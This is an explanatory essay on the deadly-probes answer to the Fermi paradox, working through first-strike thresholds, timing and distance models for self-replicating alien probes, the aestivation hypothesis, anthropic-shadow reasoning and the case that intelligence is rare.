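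The remaining six include unseen parties, but only in simulations, in informal arguments or in games where replies arrive instantly. Korhonen (2013) argues that an attacker must correctly identify its target, hit it, destroy it and escape retaliation from anyone it has not detected. If each step has a 95% chance of success, the chance that at least one fails is still about 19%. Jebari and Asker (2024) argue that finding one civilization nearby would imply that there are many unseen ones and that some mechanism keeps them from attacking, which would make a first strike unnecessary.

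In Dam's main example, an agent faces a known aggressor, which is also the natural case for two species of killer probe. Time runs in steps, and the agent has a 90% chance of surviving any step in which nobody attacks it. Its strike has a 90% chance of destroying the aggressor, and the aggressor's attack has a 99% chance of destroying the agent. Nobody attacks the agent in the first step.

This calculation counts how many of three steps the agent still exists to begin. It is certain to begin the first and has a 0.9 probability of beginning the second. If it has struck, the aggressor has a 10% chance of remaining to attack, so the agent's probability of reaching the third step is 0.9 × 0.9 × (1 − 0.1 × 0.99) = 0.73. If it has done nothing, that probability is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.008. The expected number of steps is therefore 2.63 for striking and 1.91 for doing nothing.

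Now add unseen parties. In the worst case for a striker, they would have destroyed the aggressor anyway, they protect the agent if it does nothing, and they attack it if it strikes. Doing nothing is then better by up to 0.9 steps, whereas striking is better by 0.722 steps if nobody else acts. If w is the probability that an unseen party acts, striking is sure to be the better choice as long as

w ≤ 0.722/(0.722 + 0.9) = 0.445.

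Above this threshold, the answer depends on what the agent believes the unseen parties would do. The threshold falls to 0.039 if there are two hundred later steps instead of two.

That fall comes entirely from the possibility of help. An agent that loses 10% of its chances at every step cannot gain more than about seven steps by striking, however long the period, whereas a protector who made it almost invulnerable could add up to 179 steps. Dam calculates that if unseen parties can attack but never help, the threshold is 0.471 over two later steps and 0.474 over two hundred. These figures are more relevant to a galaxy of killer probes, which have little reason to protect strangers.

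Distance also favours striking, because a faraway witness takes longer to respond. With help allowed and six later steps, the threshold is 0.398 if a reply can arrive in the first of them, but 0.768 if none can arrive before the fifth. Exposure can even help the agent. Dam constructs a case in which a strike reveals the agent to a weak attacker. This makes a stronger attacker slightly less likely to find the agent still there, so it uses its only attack elsewhere. The agent survives for an expected 4.87 steps out of seven instead of 1.97.

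The poster's baseline shows roughly when the threshold would matter. At an enemy density of one, a visible attacker has a 3% chance of having at least one enemy in range at radius 0.2, 41% at radius 0.5 and 98.5% at radius 1. If every enemy in range acts and none helps, a strike against a known aggressor is worthwhile by Dam's figures at radius 0.2 and, more narrowly, at 0.5. At radius 1, an attacker would need to know how its unseen enemies would respond. Crowded rivals therefore have a better reason not to attack than the simulation allows, and a quiet standoff is somewhat more plausible than Sandberg and Armstrong suggest.

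This only partly supports Type 2 stability. Dam's agent wants to survive as long as possible, whereas a maker with millions of probes may be willing to lose one to destroy an enemy. Dam's agents also never reproduce. Even if both species decided not to attack, each could still fear what the other was building, and that fear drives Sandberg and Armstrong's arms race.

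## Probes that miss some civilizations or arrive late

Humans have used radio since the 1880s, and nothing has attacked us. This rules out the deadly probes scenario only if the probes are perfect, meaning that they destroy every civilization before or soon after it becomes noticeable. Probes that sometimes fail or take a long time to act could still exist. The poster's last case is about whether such probes could explain the silence.

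### How killer probes could have missed us

Sandberg and Armstrong consider three reasons we might still be here. The probes may miss some civilizations, we may live in an unusual place, or the probes may not have reached us yet.

"Hunters in the Dark" rejects probes that miss some civilizations because they would not cause the silence. Suppose that 300 civilizations arise in a galaxy and that the probes have a 1% chance of missing each one. The chance that they miss at least one is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) similarly argues that self-destruction would do little to explain an empty sky if only 99% of civilizations destroyed themselves.

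Probes that miss fewer civilizations are also less likely to miss us. If N civilizations arise and the probes miss each with probability m, the chance that they miss exactly one is about Nm × e^(−Nm). With 10,000 civilizations, this chance peaks at 37% when the miss rate is one in 10,000. It falls to 0.05% at one in 1,000, because the probes would almost certainly miss more than one, and to 9% at one in 100,000, because they would probably miss none. Imperfect probes could therefore explain both the silence and our survival, but the chance stays above 10% only across a thirtyfold range of miss rates, which is narrow given that nobody knows how to estimate the miss rate.

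An unusual location could protect a civilization if probes had trouble getting there or no reason to go. The Sun's location is ordinary, and so is the material around it. In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, Sandberg points out that most solid surfaces in the solar system are dry gravel in very low gravity, and that the same seems to be true everywhere. A probe that can mine asteroids elsewhere can mine ours. He also says that a probe able to travel 7.7 light years could hop from star to star across most of the Milky Way, while one with a slightly shorter range would be confined to a small group of neighbouring stars. We might live in a group that the probes could not reach, but the same limit would have kept them from many other civilizations too.

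The probes may have spread through the galaxy long ago, and one may now be on its way to us, since noticing a newcomer and travelling to it both take time. Whether a probe would arrive soon enough depends on how quickly newcomers launch probes of their own. It is less plausible that the probes are still spreading and have not reached our neighbourhood yet. By Hart's estimate, crossing the galaxy at a tenth of the speed of light takes at most two million years, or 0.02% of the galaxy's age, so we would have to be living at a very special time. Probes that have not reached our neighbourhood also cannot explain why it is quiet.

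### How long the probes can wait

Sandberg and Armstrong use a toy model to answer this. The time between a civilization becoming detectable and launching its own probes follows a lognormal distribution, which means that the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve. The median is 200 years and the spread, σ, is 0.25, so 95% of civilizations take between 123 and 326 years. The probability that a civilization has launched by time T is

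F(T) = Φ(ln(T/200)/0.25),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. If the probes attack each of N civilizations at time T, then

P(at least one escapes) = 1 − (1 − F(T))^N.

The poster counts our time from 1886, around when Heinrich Hertz first experimented with radio waves. Nothing had attacked us by 2013, so T had to be at least 127 years. A civilization has a 3.5% chance of having launched by 127 years and a 7.7% chance by 140 years, which we reached in 2026. The table applies the formula to both dates (these are new calculations, not the poster's). The last column gives the latest time an attack can come and still keep the risk of an escape under 1%.

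| Civilizations | Chance of an escape if T is 127 years | If T is 140 years | Latest safe attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 55% | 92 years |
| 100 | 97% | over 99.9% | 79 years |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 69 years |
| 1 million | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 49 years |

N counts every civilization that has arisen while the probes were in control, possibly over billions of years, not just those alive today. Sandberg said in the interview with Wiblin and Harris that the probes would need to intervene within a century of a civilization's first radio signals. Even that is too slow for the model if more than a handful of civilizations have arisen.

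The formula gives every civilization the same T, but we might be an unusually late case. Destroying other civilizations early does not make the late ones less likely to launch. Once the probes have left nine civilizations alone for 140 years, at least one of the nine has probably launched, however many others the probes destroyed in time.

### The nearest probe

A probe d light years away receives a newcomer's first signal d years after it is sent, then needs d/v years to travel, where v is the probe's speed as a fraction of the speed of light. The total delay is d(1 + 1/v) years. To arrive within 50 years of the signal, the probe must start within about 25 light years if it travels at close to the speed of light, and within about 4.5 light years if it travels at a tenth of the speed of light. The only stars within 4.5 light years of the Sun are the three in the Alpha Centauri system.

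Probes dense enough to respond this quickly almost everywhere should have reached us long ago. If they lie at random, as in the one-species case, then reaching 99% of newcomers within 50 years takes an average of 4.6 probes close enough to arrive in that time. The sphere from which probes could have reached us within 140 years is 2.8 times as wide and has 22 times the volume, so it should hold about 101 probes. The chance that it holds none is e⁻¹⁰¹, or about 10⁻⁴⁴. The speed of the probes makes no difference, because it changes the distances they can cover in 50 and 140 years by the same proportion. Even if probes reached only half of all newcomers within 50 years, just one civilization in four million would be left alone for 140 years.

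So the nearest probe is very unlikely to be late just because it is far away. This holds only if the probes respond to radio and could have noticed ours as early as 1886.

### Dates, medians and visibility

Probes probably could not have detected our first radio experiments. Hertz's sparks carried only across a laboratory, and powerful television broadcasts did not begin until the 1930s. If our clock starts in 1936, T is 90 years in 2026. If the median stays at 200 years, the chance that at least one of ten civilizations escapes drops from 55% to 0.7%. But a median of 200 years from the first radio experiments is only about 150 years from the first television broadcasts. With that median, the chance is 19% for ten civilizations and 87% for a hundred. The later date therefore weakens the argument but does not defeat it. It also matters for fairly sparse probes, which reach half of all newcomers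 within 50 years. The chance that they would have missed us so far rises from one in four million to about 2%.

The median matters more. Nobody has launched a self-replicating probe, so the 200-year median is a guess. In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, Sandberg says that a civilization might take 100 to 200 years after developing radio to spread through space and become very hard to wipe out, "if you're fast". Since that range is for a fast civilization, 200 years looks short for a median. If the median is 300 years, the chance that at least one of a hundred civilizations escapes by year 140 is 11%. If it is 500 years, the chance is about 0.002%, and even with a million civilizations it is only 16%.

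However, the outcome depends on the fastest civilizations, and a spread of 0.25 leaves very few fast ones. That spread seems too narrow for species that may differ in lifespan, politics and the resources of their planets. With a median of 500 years and a spread of 0.5, at least one of a hundred civilizations escapes by year 140 in 42% of cases, and at least one of a thousand almost always does. A slow median therefore helps the probes only if all civilizations are slow. That could happen if self-replicating machines are very hard to build, since they would be equally hard for everyone.

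The model also counts any launch as an escape. Guards already in place might still stop a launch, though there would have to be enough of them near every newcomer. The model also assumes that we would see whoever escaped. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (Cowing, 2026) describes interstellar expansion that can be loud, with waste heat visible across a galaxy, or quiet, with small machines that are active only occasionally. If expansion is usually quiet, the silence does not show that nobody escaped. This answers the timing argument, but it does not support deadly probes as the explanation, since the sky would then be silent because expanding civilizations are hard to see.

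### Probes that wait for a launch

Both the toy model and the argument from distance assume that the probes react when a civilization becomes detectable. If they instead react only when a new civilization builds self-replicating machines, they would have had no reason to attack us yet, and we should expect to have survived so far.

Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, describe machines of roughly this kind. Their aestivation hypothesis is that old civilizations are sleeping now (to aestivate is to sleep through the summer) because computing will take less energy when the universe is colder. Erasing one bit of information at temperature T requires at least kT ln 2 joules, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Empty space is now about 3 degrees above absolute zero. In about 1.4 trillion years it will reach its minimum, about 3 × 10⁻³⁰ degrees, and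 the same energy will then be enough for about 10³⁰ times as many erasures.

A sleeping civilization would not want to wake up and find that others had used its galaxies. In the aestivation paper, Sandberg and colleagues therefore expect it to leave automatic guardians behind, which might ban the launch of self-replicating probes. If the guardians slowly add backup copies of themselves, the system has a nonzero chance of lasting forever. The guardians have to tolerate newcomers up to some limit. Preventing young civilizations from arising at all would be the simplest policy, but Sandberg and colleagues, citing the poster, rule this out because we exist.

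The reason for sleeping has not held up well. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, show that a civilization does not have to dump its waste heat into empty space. It can run an engine between a hot object and a cold one, use the work to erase bits, and put the resulting disorder into the cold object. It loses nothing by doing this now. Waiting helps only after the civilization has gained control of all the matter it can reach and used up every such temperature difference, so for now it does best to take as much of the universe as it can. This removes the sleepers' motive, but others could still want guardians. In the interview, Sandberg imagines "green aliens" who find the universe lovely and want to keep others from industrializing it.

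Such a motive is necessary because waiting is a poor strategy for a maker that wants newcomers dead. Newcomers are weakest before they have spaceflight, and by the time they can build replicators they may be able to defend themselves. Brin's xenophobes would attack at the first radio signal or much earlier. Probes triggered by a launch make more sense if their maker tolerates neighbours that stay at home, an idea similar to the zoo hypothesis.

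We could test for these probes by building a self-replicating probe of our own. If nothing stopped us, Sandberg told Wiblin and Harris, we could be fairly certain that there are no overseers. But he called the test risky, because they might respond by sending an asteroid at us rather than stopping us peacefully. A replicator that stayed on the Moon might also prove nothing, if the overseers object only to machines that leave for other stars. Until somebody runs the test, these probes are compatible with everything we observe, so none of it is evidence for them.

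### Does survival count as evidence?

In the case so far, our survival counts as evidence against probes that respond to radio. Suppose such probes would destroy 99% of civilizations within a century of their first signals. If we began with even odds that these probes exist, our survival would reduce that probability to about 1% by Bayes' theorem.

The usual objection is that the observation selection effect in Kipping's model applies here too, since only survivors can consider the matter. On this view, our survival is not evidence either way, and the odds are still even. Leaky probes would also seem much more plausible. In the example with 10,000 civilizations and a miss rate of one in 100,000, the chance of exactly one miss was only 9%, mostly because there would probably be none. Given that the probes missed at least one civilization, the chance that they missed only one is 95%.

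Sandberg has himself defended a version of this objection. In a 2010 paper, he, Ćirković and Nick Bostrom argued that the historical record gives no reliable estimate of the risk of events that would certainly have extinguished humanity (quoted in Thomas 2024, *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*). They used the term "anthropic shadow" for the histories that nobody could have survived to observe. If they were right, the poster's appeal to our existence would be much weaker.

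Thomas argues that they were wrong, using the example of two people, Jack and Jill. Jack lives on Earth, where a supervolcano could end all life. Jill lives on Mars, where this can't happen. If an eruption had ended life on Earth, Jill would still have been alive to see it, so Earth's long survival is clearly evidence for her that deadly eruptions are rare. Jack knows everything about Earth's history that Jill does. He also knows that he is Jack, but this has no bearing on volcanoes, so he should reach the same conclusion.

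The objection rests on a real statistical effect. Suppose a supervolcano erupts in half of all generations and life has a 10% chance of surviving each eruption. In the histories where life survives, eruptions happen in only one generation in eleven, so the record understates the true rate by a factor of 5.5. But with eruptions in half of all generations, life would have only a 0.25% chance of surviving even ten generations. Survival is therefore strong evidence that the true rate is low, and Thomas shows that this evidence exactly offsets the missing eruptions. A survivor who finds eruptions in one generation in eleven should conclude that the true rate is about one in eleven.

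Thomas's argument is most open to dispute where it keeps the number of observers out of ordinary reasoning about chances. Under the self-indication assumption, which favours hypotheses with more observers, the killer-probe hypothesis does badly in any case, because the probes reduce that number. Sandberg and colleagues note in their 2017 paper that the aestivation hypothesis does well under this assumption, because the dormant civilizations could one day run an enormous number of minds.

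Thomas's conclusion is easier to accept for killer probes that respond to radio than for Kipping's infections, which can prevent observers from arising at all. People were alive in 1900 whether or not such probes existed. Someone then could have predicted that the probes, if they existed and were quick enough to silence the galaxy, would probably strike before 2000. No strike came, and it is hard to see why the people who lived through that century should ignore this evidence.

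### If intelligence is rare

Sandberg and Armstrong allow one exception to their argument. If intelligence is rare, the probes have few civilizations to stop, so even slow or unreliable probes might stop them all. With only two civilizations and an attack at 140 years, the toy model gives a 15% chance of an escape. But a galaxy where only two civilizations arose would be nearly silent even without probes.

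Sandberg and colleagues argued in 2018 that we may well live in such a galaxy. They start from the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilizations in the galaxy by multiplying seven factors, from the rate at which stars form to the average lifetime of a civilization. They replace single guesses with ranges, as in Sandberg's example with nine factors, and the range for the origin of life is enormous. If life begins at a rate λ per unit of volume and time, the chance that it begins on a suitable planet is 1 − e^(−λVt), where V is the volume of suitable material and t is the time available. The value of t is uncertain by about three powers of ten, V by at least 20, and λ by far more, since life may have required a long sequence of molecules to come together by chance.

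Sandberg (2018) summarizes the result in a blog post also titled *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*. The estimated number of civilizations in the galaxy has an average of 27 million but a median of about one. The estimates, which reflect our ignorance and are not measurements, also give a 53% chance that we are alone in the Milky Way and a 30% chance that we are alone in the visible universe.

The silence should then most change our estimates of the factors we know least about. Sandberg compares the factors to a chain of springs, in which the softest stretch furthest. The uncertainty about how life and intelligence begin spans at least 100 powers of ten, compared with about seven for how long civilizations last. Killer probes would shorten those lifetimes, so an empty sky is much better evidence that life or intelligence rarely begins than that something kills it. But if scientists narrowed the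 uncertainty about the early steps to less than seven powers of ten, for example after finding life elsewhere that had begun independently, the silence might point to short lifetimes, and killer probes would be one possible cause.

In 2018, Wiblin and Harris asked Sandberg how likely the deadly probes scenario was, and he said "perhaps one percent or less". He gave the aestivation hypothesis about 10%, adding that this might be because he came up with it. Both numbers are personal judgements. Since a sleeping civilization would need machines to guard it, he was in effect giving about ten times more weight to machines that tolerate us until we expand than to machines that kill on sight. He said this a year before Bennett and colleagues published their objection to the reason for sleeping.
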